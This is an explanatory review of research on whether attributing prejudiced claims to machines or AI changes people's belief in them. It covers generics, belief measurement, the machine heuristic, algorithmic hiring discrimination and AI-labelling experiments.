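# How Perceived Machine Authority Changes Belief in Prejudiced Claims

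## Prejudiced claims, source authority and how belief is measured

Perceived machine authority is the extent to which people find a claim more believable because a machine produced it. It matters most for claims that readers cannot easily check, including many about women, men, ethnic groups or migrants. People now meet such claims in chatbot answers, automatic summaries and search engines' autocomplete suggestions. One Spanish suggestion from Google was "El hombre reprime sus sentimientos" ("Men suppress their feelings"). Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, showed similar statements to Spanish speakers after telling some of them that an AI had generated part of what they would read.

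A machine source makes the sentence "men suppress their feelings" more believable only if the source itself raises someone's degree of belief in it. Degree of belief, or credence, runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If a reader gives the sentence a credence of 0.50 when no author is named and 0.60 when it is labelled "generated by AI", the attribution effect is the difference, 0.10. This effect is hard to measure because the sentence doesn't specify how many men suppress their feelings, so it is unclear what a believer believes, and because experiments seldom record credence.

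### What makes a claim prejudiced

A prejudiced claim is a statement that ascribes a trait to a social group, or to people because they belong to it, more strongly than the evidence supports. The trait can be flattering. *True and Moral by Repetition* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) used only positive stereotypes, such as "Women are nurturing" and "Italians are family-oriented", selected from a list that ChatGPT wrote. The definition does not require hostile motives, so it can also apply to claims made by software.

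"Men suppress their feelings" is a generic, a generalisation with no stated quantity. Another item from the Spanish experiment, "Women tend to hold fewer positions of power", is a statistical claim. The words "tend to" are vague, but an investigator can check "fewer" by counting. The researchers took the sentence from a human author and classed it as a well-established fact. It states a difference between groups without ascribing any inner trait to women. A statistical claim becomes prejudiced when it inflates the figure.

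Even an accurate statistic about a group can lead to a prejudiced claim about an individual, such as "he is a man, so he must be hiding what he feels". Suppose that 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women habitually hide their feelings (the figures are invented). In an office with equal numbers of both, learning that a new colleague is a man should raise one's credence that he hides his feelings from 0.50 to 0.60. Saying that he "must be" hiding them implies a credence close to 1, which the statistic does not justify.

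### Why generics survive counterexamples

One man who talks freely about his feelings refutes "all men suppress their feelings", but not the generic claim "men suppress their feelings". *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?* (2024), an analysis of more than a million tweets, gives the example "the Russians are violating Ukrainian sovereignty". The existence of Russian civilians who have no part in the war does not disprove this claim.

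Much of the thinking about generics goes back to the Princeton philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, who argued in 2008 that they express the mind's default way of generalising, which does not work by counting. People accept "Lions have manes" and reject "Lions are male", although more lions are male than have manes. They also accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria", although few mosquitoes do. On Leslie's account, some generics hold because the property is characteristic of the kind. Others hold because the property is striking or dangerous, and these need only a few instances, since it would be risky to wait and find out what percentage of tigers eat people. Applied to social groups, this would explain how people go from the conduct of a few individuals to a belief about everyone of the same nationality. *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning* (2023) treats "Scots are drunkards"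 in this way, and adds that the sentence also implies a comparison, such as that Scots drink more than the English.

The claim about danger is less well supported than its fame suggests. In *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues review the evidence and point to experiments by Tasimi and colleagues (2017), in which a striking property made people more willing to accept generics about animals and artefacts but not about humans. This exception is awkward because the effect was supposed to explain hostile stereotypes.

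A rival family of accounts treats people as rough statisticians. Hoorens, Hermans and Bruckmüller (2026), in *Why boys cry and don't cry*, propose that a generic feels true once the frequency of the trait passes some threshold, and that the threshold moves with the content of the sentence and with its context. Ryu and colleagues (2022) had already put numbers on a version of this idea, and Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, reproduced their equation from the published ratings:

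A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Here A is acceptance of the generic, from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept). P is prevalence, the perceived chance from 0 to 100 that a member of the kind has the property. C is cue validity, or how likely it seems, from −3 to +3, that something with the property belongs to this kind and not to a neighbouring one. Suppose someone thinks that 40 per cent of men suppress their feelings. If she also thinks that a person with this habit is no more likely to be a man than a woman (C = 0), the equation predicts a rating of −0.21 for "Men suppress their feelings", a faint rejection. If she thinks that such a person is much more likely to be a man (C = 2), it predicts 1.31, so she accepts the sentence while believing that it is false of most men. The equation explains 55 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. Ryu and colleagues fitted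 it to items such as "Ducks lay eggs" and "Dolls wear dresses", so applying it to men and their feelings is an extrapolation.

People can infer more from a generic than they would require before asserting it. Neufeld and colleagues describe an experiment by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) with invented animals called lorches. Some people were told what share of lorches had purple feathers, and the shares at which they accepted "Lorches have purple feathers" averaged about 69 per cent. Others, who were given only the sentence, guessed that about 96 per cent had them. For "most lorches" the two figures were nearly equal, at 77 and 78. Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal later objected that averaging all the shares at which people say "true" does not reveal the lowest share they would accept. When they let people set that minimum on a continuous scale, the gap also appeared for "most", "some",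 "typically" and "usually". So a chatbot that writes "most men" instead of "men" may do little to prevent the stronger inference. A reader who trusts the sentence and concludes that nearly all men are like this will be too confident that the next man he meets is like this.

Some researchers think generics do more harm than leaving people with a wrong percentage. In *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025) argue that generics lead children in particular to see a group as a natural kind with a fixed inner nature, even when the content is harmless or runs against the stereotype ("Girls are great at math"). The evidence for adults is more mixed. Neufeld and colleagues cite Noyes and Keil (2019), who found that generics suggested such an inner nature mainly when the trait was biological.

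This makes generics hard to score. An experimenter who scores "men suppress their feelings" as false has chosen a threshold for how many men must do so, but participants never saw that threshold. Two people who agree that 40 per cent of men suppress their feelings may still choose opposite ends of the scale. One remedy is to ask for the percentage directly. Another is to compare ratings of the same sentence under different conditions without deciding whether it is true, because the sentence is equally vague in each condition.

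### What a rating records

Mattavelli and colleagues asked participants to rate how true or false each stereotype was, on a scale from 1 to 6 in one experiment and from 0 to 100 in another. This comes close to measuring credence, though a participant who answers 60 out of 100 could mean that the stereotype is "probably true" or that it is "true of 60 per cent of them".

Agreement is a looser measure of belief. Serrano and colleagues offered five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", called the result "perceived certainty", and drew a conclusion about credibility, but agreement, certainty and credibility are different things. Agreement differs most from belief when a sentence can also be read as a rule of conduct. *What a Loaded Generalization* (Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes, 2015) distinguishes descriptive generics from normative ones, and "a boy doesn't cry" is easy to read as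 normative. A father who agrees with it may know that boys cry and think that they should stop. The middle option is also unclear, since a 3 out of 5 might express ignorance, a belief that about half of men fit the description, or dislike of the question.

People can judge the credibility of a claim or of its source, and someone may find an encyclopaedia credible in general while doubting one line in it. Peters, DeJesus and colleagues (2026) asked for judgments about the claim. Laypeople found generics from scientific writing ("statins reduce cardiovascular events") more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and two language models rated them higher still. The researchers also note that language models often use generics when they summarise research, so people who get their science from a chatbot may receive it in the form they are most inclined to interpret too broadly.

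People share claims because they find them funny or infuriating as well as because they believe them, so a study that measures only willingness to share cannot show that anyone's belief changed. Researchers therefore test belief and sharing separately. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports that short prompts to think about accuracy have helped people both when they evaluate content and when they share it.

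Moral disapproval is also distinct from disbelief. Mattavelli and colleagues had one set of participants rate the truth of each stereotype and another rate how wrong it would be to apply it to a new member of the stereotyped group, so that neither rating could influence the other. A person can believe that women are nurturing and still think it wrong to assign a new female colleague to organise office birthdays. (Philosophers disagree about whether believing such a generalisation can itself be wrong.) Disapproval may also affect other measures, since participants who find a statement offensive have a reason to rate it lower regardless of what they privately believe.

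### Label, advice and repetition

A machine can affect belief in a prejudiced claim by at least three routes, and each needs its own comparison.

The label is the most direct. To isolate its effect, an experimenter shows everyone the same words and varies only what they are told about the author. If one group reads real AI text and the other reads real human text, any difference between the groups could come from the style, the length or the arguments, so the result can't be interpreted as evidence about authority.

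Advice influences people over many decisions. A recruiter may follow a program's recommendations on a hundred applications, and if the program rates women lower, she may learn to do the same without reading any claim about women. Bias inheritance means repeating a system's error after its advice has stopped. Experiments test for this by comparing people who work with the advice to people who do the same task without it, then having both groups complete a round without advice. Serrano and colleagues cite Vicente and Matute (2023) as evidence that AI has lasting effects on people's decisions, and find the contrast with their own weak results for labels interesting. The two findings need not conflict, because an experiment on labels doesn't test the effect of repeated advice.

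People tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, even without trusting a source. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In the experiments by Mattavelli and colleagues, each participant saw 20 of the 40 stereotypes for two seconds each, then rated all 40. The computer randomly selected a different 20 for each participant, so a stereotype that was more plausible to begin with was equally likely to be repeated or new.

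Outside the laboratory, people encounter machine authority and repetition together. Someone who sees "men suppress their feelings" in the search box every week knows that a machine put it there, and the claim also becomes more familiar each time. An experiment that changes the source label and finds no effect is therefore weak evidence about what that person believes after a year of searching.

### Effect sizes and discernment

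Cohen's d is the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary around their average. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Hedges' g is the same measure with a correction for small samples.

In the first experiment by Mattavelli and colleagues, the average truth rating was 3.93 for new stereotypes and 4.14 for repeated ones, a difference of 0.21 on the six-point scale. Dividing by the spread of the ratings gives a d of about 0.29. The paper reports 0.37 because it uses a variant, d_z, that divides by the spread of each person's difference between repeated and new items, which is narrower when people are consistent. Both figures are correct, but comparing a d_z from one study with a d from another can mislead readers about which effect is larger. An effect can also be too small for a study to distinguish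 from chance. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught people common misinformation tactics. They found a benefit of 0.23 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.15), which was not statistically significant with 749 participants spread over five groups.

Their measure of benefit was discernment, the mean belief in true statements minus the mean belief in false ones. Suppose that readers give the true claims in a set an average credence of 0.70 and the false ones 0.40, so discernment is 0.30. If a banner warning that AI makes mistakes lowers those averages to 0.58 and 0.28, belief in the false claims falls by 0.12, but discernment is still 0.30. The readers have become more suspicious but no better at telling true claims from false ones. In a study that asked only about false claims, the banner would appear to have worked.

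Guo and colleagues also tested their lesson on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to answer as American adults would. When the lesson covered only the tricks, the model's ratings of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 out of 7, but its ratings of false claims did not fall. Discernment halved, from 0.88 to 0.44. When they added a reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim false, discernment rose to 1.96.

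To compute discernment, an experimenter needs some statements known to be true and others known to be false. For claims about social groups, that means statistical claims with a figure or a clear comparison. With only stereotypes, as in the set Mattavelli and colleagues used, an experimenter can tell whether belief rose or fell, but not whether participants' judgment improved.

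## Why people see machines as impartial, and what that does to judgments of discrimination

The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine is objective, accurate and free of motives. S. Shyam Sundar, a media psychologist at Pennsylvania State University, described it in 2008 as one of several shortcuts that an interface's features can trigger. A reader who notices that software picked a news story may conclude, without examining the story, that nobody slanted the choice. By the same shortcut, a reader might take "men suppress their feelings" as a finding when a search engine suggests it but as a grievance when a recently divorced neighbour says it.

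Most experiments on perceived impartiality concern decisions, such as whom to hire, rather than claims. They are still relevant to belief, because people who see an unequal decision may explain it by concluding that the stereotype is true.

### Whether prejudice needs a motive

The reasoning behind the heuristic is that machines have no motives and prejudice requires one, so what a machine produces is not prejudiced.

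The first premise is roughly right about a program that ranks job applications, since the program gains nothing by rejecting women, but it leaves out the people who build and use the program. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, point out that a programmer could write an algorithm that scores women lower than men. Their participants did not fully accept the premise either, and attributed a good deal of prejudice to an algorithm, though less than to a person. In the first of eight studies, 230 Americans read about a technology company whose first-stage screener, either a self-learning algorithm or a human HR specialist, gave women lower ratings than men. They rated how far they agreed that the screener was sexist, was prejudiced, disliked women and did not want to hire them for skilled jobs. Average agreement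 was 72 out of 100 for the human and 54 for the algorithm (d = 0.69).

The second premise is true only if prejudice means hostility, which requires a mind. A claim can be prejudiced without a motive behind it, and the way software learns can lead it to make such claims without anyone intending it.

The standard example is Amazon's experimental recruiting program, which marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain" or the names of women's colleges. Amazon says recruiters never used it. When a program is trained on past hiring decisions, its scores are adjusted to match recruiters' choices, so if the recruiters marked women down, the scores that best fit the record will too.

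Training a hiring program on outcomes instead of recruiters' opinions does not always help. Suppose a firm hired 100 men and 100 women, and three years later 80 of the men and 60 of the women were still there (the figures are invented). A program that learns to predict who will stay will score women lower, and its predictions will match the record. But if the women left because the firm seldom promoted them, the scores reflect the firm's conduct while appearing to measure something about women. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data may not solve this, because other details, such as membership of a chess club, can serve as a proxy, or stand-in, for it. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) notes that postcodes in the United States can act as a proxy for race when lenders assess credit risk. Data can also underrepresent some groups. The paper reports that most datasets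 for training facial recognition are more than 75 per cent male and 80 per cent pale-skinned, and that the resulting systems misidentify darker-skinned women.

Language models learn from text in a similar way. If many people have written down a generic claim, a model is likely to reproduce it, whether or not any of them had good evidence for it.

A machine may still be fairer than the person it replaces. Bigman and colleagues cite the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who argues that bias is easier to correct in an algorithm than in people, and they decline to call milder reactions to algorithms irrational. Someone who thinks a particular program is probably less biased than a particular recruiter could well be right. People who rely on the heuristic go wrong when they assume that machines are always fairer, without checking the particular case.

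### From an unequal outcome to a stereotype

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found that people see less bias in gender and racial disparities when an algorithm, rather than a human, produced them. They attribute this to people's beliefs about how algorithms work, not to motives. People believe that an algorithm applies its rules blindly and ignores what is particular about each individual, so it seems more likely than a human to treat everyone equally.

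People are partly right to see machines as impartial, because software can apply a rule identically to every applicant. But it doesn't follow that the rule is neutral between groups. For example, a rule that deducts a point for any employment gap longer than six months will mark down more women than men wherever more women take long parental leave.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli found that members of stigmatised groups shared this perception. They also found that it made people less willing to act against a potentially discriminatory outcome and led them to endorse the stereotypes that fuel discrimination. Endorsing these stereotypes is the consequence most directly related to belief in prejudiced claims.

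A simple model shows why trusting the procedure might strengthen the stereotype. Imagine someone who learns that a firm's screening favours men, and who sees only two possible causes. Either the screener is biased, or the men who applied were better qualified. Let b be her credence, before she hears about the gap, that the screener is biased, and r her credence that the men were better. Assume that the two causes are independent, that either would be enough to produce the gap, and that nothing else could. By Bayes' theorem, her credence that the men were better should then become

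r ÷ [1 − (1 − r)(1 − b)]

Suppose r is 0.30. If the screener is a man whom she thinks probably biased (b = 0.60), the gap raises her credence to 0.42. If it is an algorithm that she thinks probably fair (b = 0.20), her credence rises to 0.68. Nobody has told her anything about women. She has trusted a machine to be impartial and filled in the rest herself, and given her starting assumptions she has reasoned correctly. Her error, if there is one, lies in the 0.20. (A further leap takes her from the men who applied to this firm to men in general.)

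Not all studies find that people judge algorithms more leniently than humans. In nine experiments on racism, sexism and ageism with more than 6,000 people, Morewedge, Çeliktutan and Cadario found that participants saw as much bias in algorithms' decisions as in other people's, and less in their own (Boston University, *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*). This is hard to reconcile with Bonezzi and Ostinelli's result. One possible reason is that these participants had just made the same kind of decisions themselves, which may have made it easier to imagine how race or age could affect a result. But that is a guess, and how much more lenient people are toward machines remains uncertain.

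### Outrage and legal liability

Bigman and colleagues, who were mainly interested in anger, predicted that people would be less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible, because they would see less prejudice behind it. They called this the "algorithmic outrage deficit". In their second study, with the same hiring story and 770 participants, outrage averaged 61 out of 100 for the algorithm and 73 for the HR specialist (d = 0.42). The difference in attributed prejudice statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. An initial sample of 240 had not produced a significant result, so the researchers registered a plan to extend it to about 800. Five further experiments, which covered race and age as well as gender, showed the same pattern, with effects from d = 0.26 to d = 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, about 1,500 people chosen to resemble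 the British population, and is probably the best guide to the general public.

Although participants felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated, they still recognized the discrimination. In the first study, they rated the algorithm 80 out of 100 for having discriminated against women and treated the sexes differently, compared with 89 for the human. The company did not necessarily escape blame either. Anger at the company rose by 41 points after the discrimination was revealed when an algorithm did the screening, and by 49 when a human did. But participants had disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, and the final levels of anger, 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the human, did not differ significantly.

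This leniency was greater among people who said they knew more about AI. When the researchers tested 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who reported more knowledge showed a larger gap between their outrage at a human and at an algorithm. Perhaps they thought of bias as a fault in the data, but the researchers did not ask for their reasons. They also relied on participants' ratings of their own knowledge, which may not be accurate.

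Another study changed perceived prejudice directly, because a statistical link between perceived prejudice and outrage does not prove that one causes the other. The 783 participants imagined that the discrimination had occurred at Amazon. One group read nothing about the algorithm's origins, a second read that it came from a company run by men and known for its hostility to women, and a third read that it came from a company run by women that paid both sexes equally. Both measures ran from 1 to 7.

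| Who or what discriminated | Attributed prejudice | Moral outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Human HR specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, origins not given | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from an egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

Participants were as outraged by the algorithm as by the human when its programmers were sexist. This supports the account based on motive, although participants may also have been expressing their opinion of the company. The result for egalitarian programmers is more troubling, because the applicants were treated just as badly. A well-meaning developer can train a program on biased records, and the public may then be slower to object.

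Participants attributed more prejudice to the algorithm when the text made it seem more human by describing it as forming tastes and opinions, but they were no more outraged. The researchers suggest that such a description also encourages people to trust and forgive the algorithm.

The legal study used only men, 225 of them, to get the reactions of people whom the discrimination did not affect. The men read that rejected women were suing the company for intentional discrimination under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and that such a claim requires proof of intent. Support for finding the company liable averaged 49 out of 100 when an algorithm had done the screening and 67 when a human had (d = 0.61). The men's leniency toward the algorithm was defensible under that standard, because an algorithm's low ratings are weaker evidence of intent than a person's. But Title VII also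 allows claims against practices that have unjustified unequal effects, and a juror would be wrong to apply the same leniency to those claims, because they do not require proof of intent.

### When people withdraw the benefit of the doubt

Most of these participants were judging discrimination against other people. In the large British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did, while among women the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.052). Sarial-Abi and Giannetti studied people from the disadvantaged group and argue that such people react most harshly when an algorithm seems to sort people into social categories as humans do.

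In one experiment, 191 women read that a company's recruiting algorithm had been biased either against female applicants or in their favour. Attitudes to the company averaged 2.53 out of 7 among women who read about bias against female applicants and 3.55 among the others. The first group also agreed more strongly that the algorithm had relied on ideas such as "women are emotional". This belief explained about a fifth of the difference in attitude, so the main reason for the harsher reaction may have been the harm to female applicants.

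Three later experiments varied the cause of the error. Black participants were less willing to recommend a hospital whose facial recognition had failed Black doctors if they learned that its training data were unrepresentative (3.24 out of 7, against 4.04 when they did not learn this). They also thought worse of a car insurer that overcharged Black customers if its algorithm had used a proxy (1.81 against 2.34). But women judged a university more favorably when the algorithm that disadvantaged female students had relied on a statistical rule, meaning factual historical information about the group (4.66 against 4.11).

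The result for statistical rules shows that participants relied on the machine heuristic even where one might expect them not to. They seem to have regarded a fact about women in general as objective, and therefore as an acceptable basis for treating individual women differently, even though such a fact does not establish what any one woman is like.

Sarial-Abi and Giannetti also analysed 2,244 complaints by older Americans to the US consumer finance regulator, all of which mentioned algorithms, computers, software or automation. Complaints that used words such as "bias" or "unfair" were more likely to contain words linked to age stereotypes. This is weak evidence that the complainants thought an algorithm had stereotyped them, because the list of age-related words included "grandchild", "vacation" and "cottage", which an older person might use in any letter.

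These harsh reactions can be consistent with the outrage deficit, because none of the experiments included a human decision-maker, and the same participants might have been even angrier at a person. The experiments do show that leniency depends on how people think the machine works, which also fits the result for sexist programmers.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, tested whether explaining how algorithms learn makes people more critical of them. All 716 American participants read about a hiring algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than similarly qualified White ones. A third got no explanation, a third were told that the algorithm had been trained on past human decisions, and the rest were also told that it could perpetuate the biases in those decisions. Both explanations made participants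 more likely to agree that algorithms reproduce human bias, but neither changed the average ratings of fairness or trust. For the fairness of the outcomes, rated from −3 to +3, the estimated effect of each explanation was about −0.16, with a standard error of 0.20.

There are reasons not to read too much into this result. Ratings were already low, at about −1.4 for both fairness of outcomes and trust, because participants had read in the story that an investigation had found the disparity. This left little room for the explanation to lower them further. It might matter more to people who have not yet noticed that anything is wrong, as is usually the case when someone reads a chatbot's answer. Being told that algorithms can perpetuate bias also had some effect on White participants, lowering their ratings of fair outcomes by 0.56 points more than other participants' ratings, and their trust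 by 0.69 points more.

Lima and colleagues also gave half of the participants a short account of racial discrimination by American employers. White participants who read it rated the algorithm's outcomes about 0.27 points less fair, while participants from other racial groups who read it rated them 0.39 points fairer. The researchers suggest that reminders of human prejudice made the algorithm look better by comparison, even though it discriminated too. Only 127 of the 344 participants from other racial groups identified as Black, so most did not belong to the group the algorithm discriminated against, but the researchers report that the pattern held when they divided participants more finely by race.

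### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Comparison with a human alternative also helps explain why research on trust in algorithms seems to reach opposite conclusions. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people moved their numerical estimates further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human even when the algorithm performs better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make errors in its forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster.

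Visible mistakes therefore make aversion to algorithms more likely. So do tasks that seem to require human skills, where people consider human decisions fairer. Hiring is often seen as such a task. In an experiment by Kübler and her co-authors (2022), participants acting as workers chose a human manager more often than an algorithm to decide whether they or a rival got a job, and those acting as managers preferred to make the decision themselves. Workers became more favourable to the algorithm when they knew it did not use their gender. Appreciation of algorithms is more likely when a task looks like calculation, or when people distrust the human alternative. Lima and colleagues cite research in which women were more willing to have an algorithm assess them for a job if the alternative was a man.

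Past experience with institutions also affects whether people see machines as impartial. In a Pew survey of 4,594 American adults that Sarial-Abi and Giannetti cite, 45 per cent of Black respondents considered financial algorithms unfair, compared with 25 per cent of White respondents. The machine heuristic is thus a tendency that some people have in some settings.

This suggests that the wording of claims about groups may matter. "Women hold fewer positions of power" looks like a result of counting, which people expect a machine to do well, while "Men suppress their feelings" sounds more like a judgment that requires knowing men. If people's appreciation of machines carries over from tasks to statements, a machine source should increase belief in the first claim more than in the second, but none of these experiments tested that.

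### Judging a decision and believing a claim

People can think a source is impartial and still not believe it. A neighbour with no grudge against men, for example, may know very little about them. Impartiality removes one reason to discount a claim, that the speaker had something to gain, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true. People who rely on the machine heuristic assume that machines are accurate as well as impartial. In Bigman and colleagues' first study, participants agreed more that an algorithm was driven by data, relied on facts and was unaffected by personal opinions (51 points) than they did about a human who behaved identically (25 points). That difference is large (d = 1.04), but 51 is only the middle of the scale, so participants didn't rate the algorithm as especially objective.

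The same researchers measured belief in a prejudiced claim directly in one study, their third. Participants read about discrimination by an algorithm or a human, then rated their agreement that "Statistically, men are better at math than women". The average ratings were 19.8 and 19.7 out of 100. With about 445 answers, the data are compatible with a difference of up to roughly five points in either direction, so a large effect is unlikely.

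This seems to conflict with Bonezzi and Ostinelli's finding that people endorse stereotypes more after an algorithm produces a disparity. The two results are compatible if participants in the third study had already attributed the disparity to bias. They rated the hiring process as very unfair whether the algorithm (18 out of 100) or the human (20) did the screening. In the model above, if b is close to 1 for both screeners, the gap in hiring is almost no evidence of a difference between men and women, so people have no reason to believe the stereotype more. The danger would then lie in ambiguous cases, where people see an unequal result without being told it is discriminatory. The study also measured belief in the stereotype with a single question, asked after others about outrage and sexism, which is a poor way to detect a belief that many people are reluctant to admit.

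Experiments that label a statement as AI-made can test belief in the claim itself, and the evidence on motive suggests that the label's effect may depend on the statement's original source. Suppose readers first see a sentence about migrants attributed to a party that campaigns against immigration. Attributing it to an AI instead would remove an obvious reason for suspicion, so belief could rise considerably. If the sentence had no named author to begin with, readers would have had less reason to suspect an agenda, so the label might raise belief less.

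## Whether saying that an AI made a claim changes belief in it

Serrano and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether an AI label changes belief in prejudiced claims. Telling people that an AI had written some of the statements they read made no detectable difference to how much they agreed with gender stereotypes, but the experiment could have detected only a fairly large difference. With other kinds of text, AI labels have sometimes lowered belief and sometimes made no difference, and in one experiment they made false claims more credible.

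### Stereotypes from a search box

The researchers recruited 122 native Spanish speakers through Prolific, a paid-study website, and gave them two questionnaires five days apart. Questionnaires A and B each contained 20 suggestions from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men need to have sexual relations", and 20 facts about gender written by a human. The researchers did not tell participants where the statements in A came from. Before B, they told participants that an AI had generated some of the statements, but not which ones. A third questionnaire, with outdated beliefs such as that cold weather is the main cause of colds, served as a control. The main comparison uses the 58 people who completed both A and B, about half in each order.

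The median rating of the autocomplete statements was 3 out of 5 both with and without the notice. If the notice had no effect, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur by chance about one time in five (p = 0.192). Participants also took about as long to answer, at 2.93 seconds without the notice and 2.97 with it. They were paying attention to the statements, because even without the notice they agreed much more with the facts (a median of 4) than with the stereotypes.

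However, participants spent 309 milliseconds longer on the facts themselves after hearing that an AI might have written them (p = 0.011). Their median agreement with the facts also rose from 4 to 5, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### What 58 people can show

The statistical power of an experiment is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. When the same people give ratings under two conditions, the smallest effect that an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting is roughly

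d_z = (1.96 + 0.84) ÷ √n

Here n is the number of people. A result must lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the extra 0.84 raises the chance of getting there from 50 to 80 per cent. With 58 people, the answer is 2.80 ÷ 7.62, or 0.37. (Serrano and colleagues used a test based on ranks, for which the figure is slightly different.)

That is the size of the effect Mattavelli and colleagues found when they showed people a stereotype once before asking them to rate it. If an AI label had an effect that large, this experiment would have missed it one time in five. It would have missed an effect of 0.20 about two times in three. The researchers would have needed 784 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.10.

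The notice also made the effect harder to find, because it covered the whole questionnaire and not particular statements. Let a be the credence that a reader would give a sentence if she were sure that an AI wrote it, and h her credence if she were sure that a person did. If she thinks there is a probability q that an AI wrote it, her credence should be qa + (1 − q)h. A notice that raises this probability from q₀ to q₁ therefore changes her credence by

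(q₁ − q₀)(a − h)

If participants put the chance of AI authorship at 20 per cent without the notice and 50 per cent with it (the figures are invented), the experiment would measure only three-tenths of the difference that a definite label makes. To produce a shift of 0.37 standard deviations, the full difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of this research.

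A and B also contained different sentences, so participants never rated the same sentence under both conditions. If the facts in B were a few words longer, that could account for some or all of the 309 milliseconds. If the stereotypes in B were slightly less plausible, the notice could have raised belief in them without changing the average. The researchers tried to match the two sets but acknowledge that length and wording may still have differed. They could have avoided the problem by showing each set with the notice to half of the participants and without it to the other half.

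The 122 participants included 89 men and 32 women. Serrano and colleagues found no consistent difference between men's and women's agreement, but with so few women they had little chance of finding one.

### Less scrutiny or more resistance

Serrano and colleagues interpret their result in two ways. In their abstract, they suggest that people may examine AI-generated content less closely than human writing. In their discussion, they note that participants spent more time on the facts and agreed with them more, which they see as signs of distrust and even resistance. On this view, people who know that an AI is involved think harder and come to value the human-written statements more by contrast.

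An unchanged median is compatible with either interpretation, or with a mixture of people who react in opposite ways. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could put an AI label on individual statements, some well supported and some weak. If the label reduces scrutiny, people should answer faster and believe weak claims more readily, so the gap in belief between well-supported and weak claims should shrink. If it provokes resistance, people should take longer and either believe all labelled claims less or become better at spotting the weak ones.

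The 309 milliseconds fit resistance better, unless the wording caused them. But the notice cannot have made participants generally suspicious, since their agreement with the facts did not fall. By contrast, *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) found that people believed news less after reading about generative AI.

The researchers also suggest that the order of the questionnaires mattered. The slowdown was significant among people who received the notice in the second round but not among those who received it in the first, perhaps because the first-round group still had AI in mind five days later, when nobody mentioned it. This is plausible, but with about 30 people in each group, the difference between the two effects (r = 0.41 and r = 0.27) could easily be due to chance.

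### Chatbots that endorse a stereotype

Other experiments with prejudiced claims have varied something besides whether the claim is labelled as coming from an AI. In *Stereo-typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2024), 990 people interacted with a chatbot that endorsed the false stereotype that men outperform women in mathematics. In one version, the chatbot's answer appeared on the screen as if someone were typing it, as in many chatbot interfaces. The researchers concluded that this animation can increase belief in the stereotype.

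*Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Reinforce the Credibility of a Sexist Stereotype* reports two experiments with 2,065 American adults. Politically conservative women rated a sexist stereotype in a chatbot's answer as more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features, while liberal women and conservative men did not. An effect in only one of several subgroups calls for some caution, although the researchers preregistered both experiments. In the expanded version, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, liberal women responded similarly to a different stereotype that they were more inclined to believe. The evidence for them is less direct. The lifelike features affected how much the chatbot seemed to have a mind and how trustworthy it seemed, and these impressions were related to belief in the stereotype. This kind of statistical link can exist even if the features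 do not change average belief.

Since a chatbot made the claim in every version, these experiments do not measure an attribution effect. But they raise doubt about the machine heuristic. If people believed chatbots mainly because machines seem objective, a chatbot that looked less like a machine should have less authority, but for these women it had more. They may have trusted it as they would trust a person. The results also suggest that a chatbot is most persuasive about a stereotype that its listener already partly accepts. A test that averages over everyone, as the Spanish one did, could miss this effect.

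In the closest experiment on migrants, *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025), 1,018 Dutch adults saw a social media post with an AI-generated image and a false claim about climate change or immigration. One image showed refugees pitching tents in a public park, which had never happened. A control group saw only the post, while the others also saw a notice from an AI system, fact-checkers or other users of the platform (a "community note"). Among the 516 people who saw posts about immigration, belief in the false claim averaged 3.31 out of 7 without a notice and 2.56 with the community note (d = 0.37). The AI notice, tagged "Made with AI", did not reduce belief significantly, but with about 130 people in each group, the experiment would often have missed effects smaller than d = 0.35.

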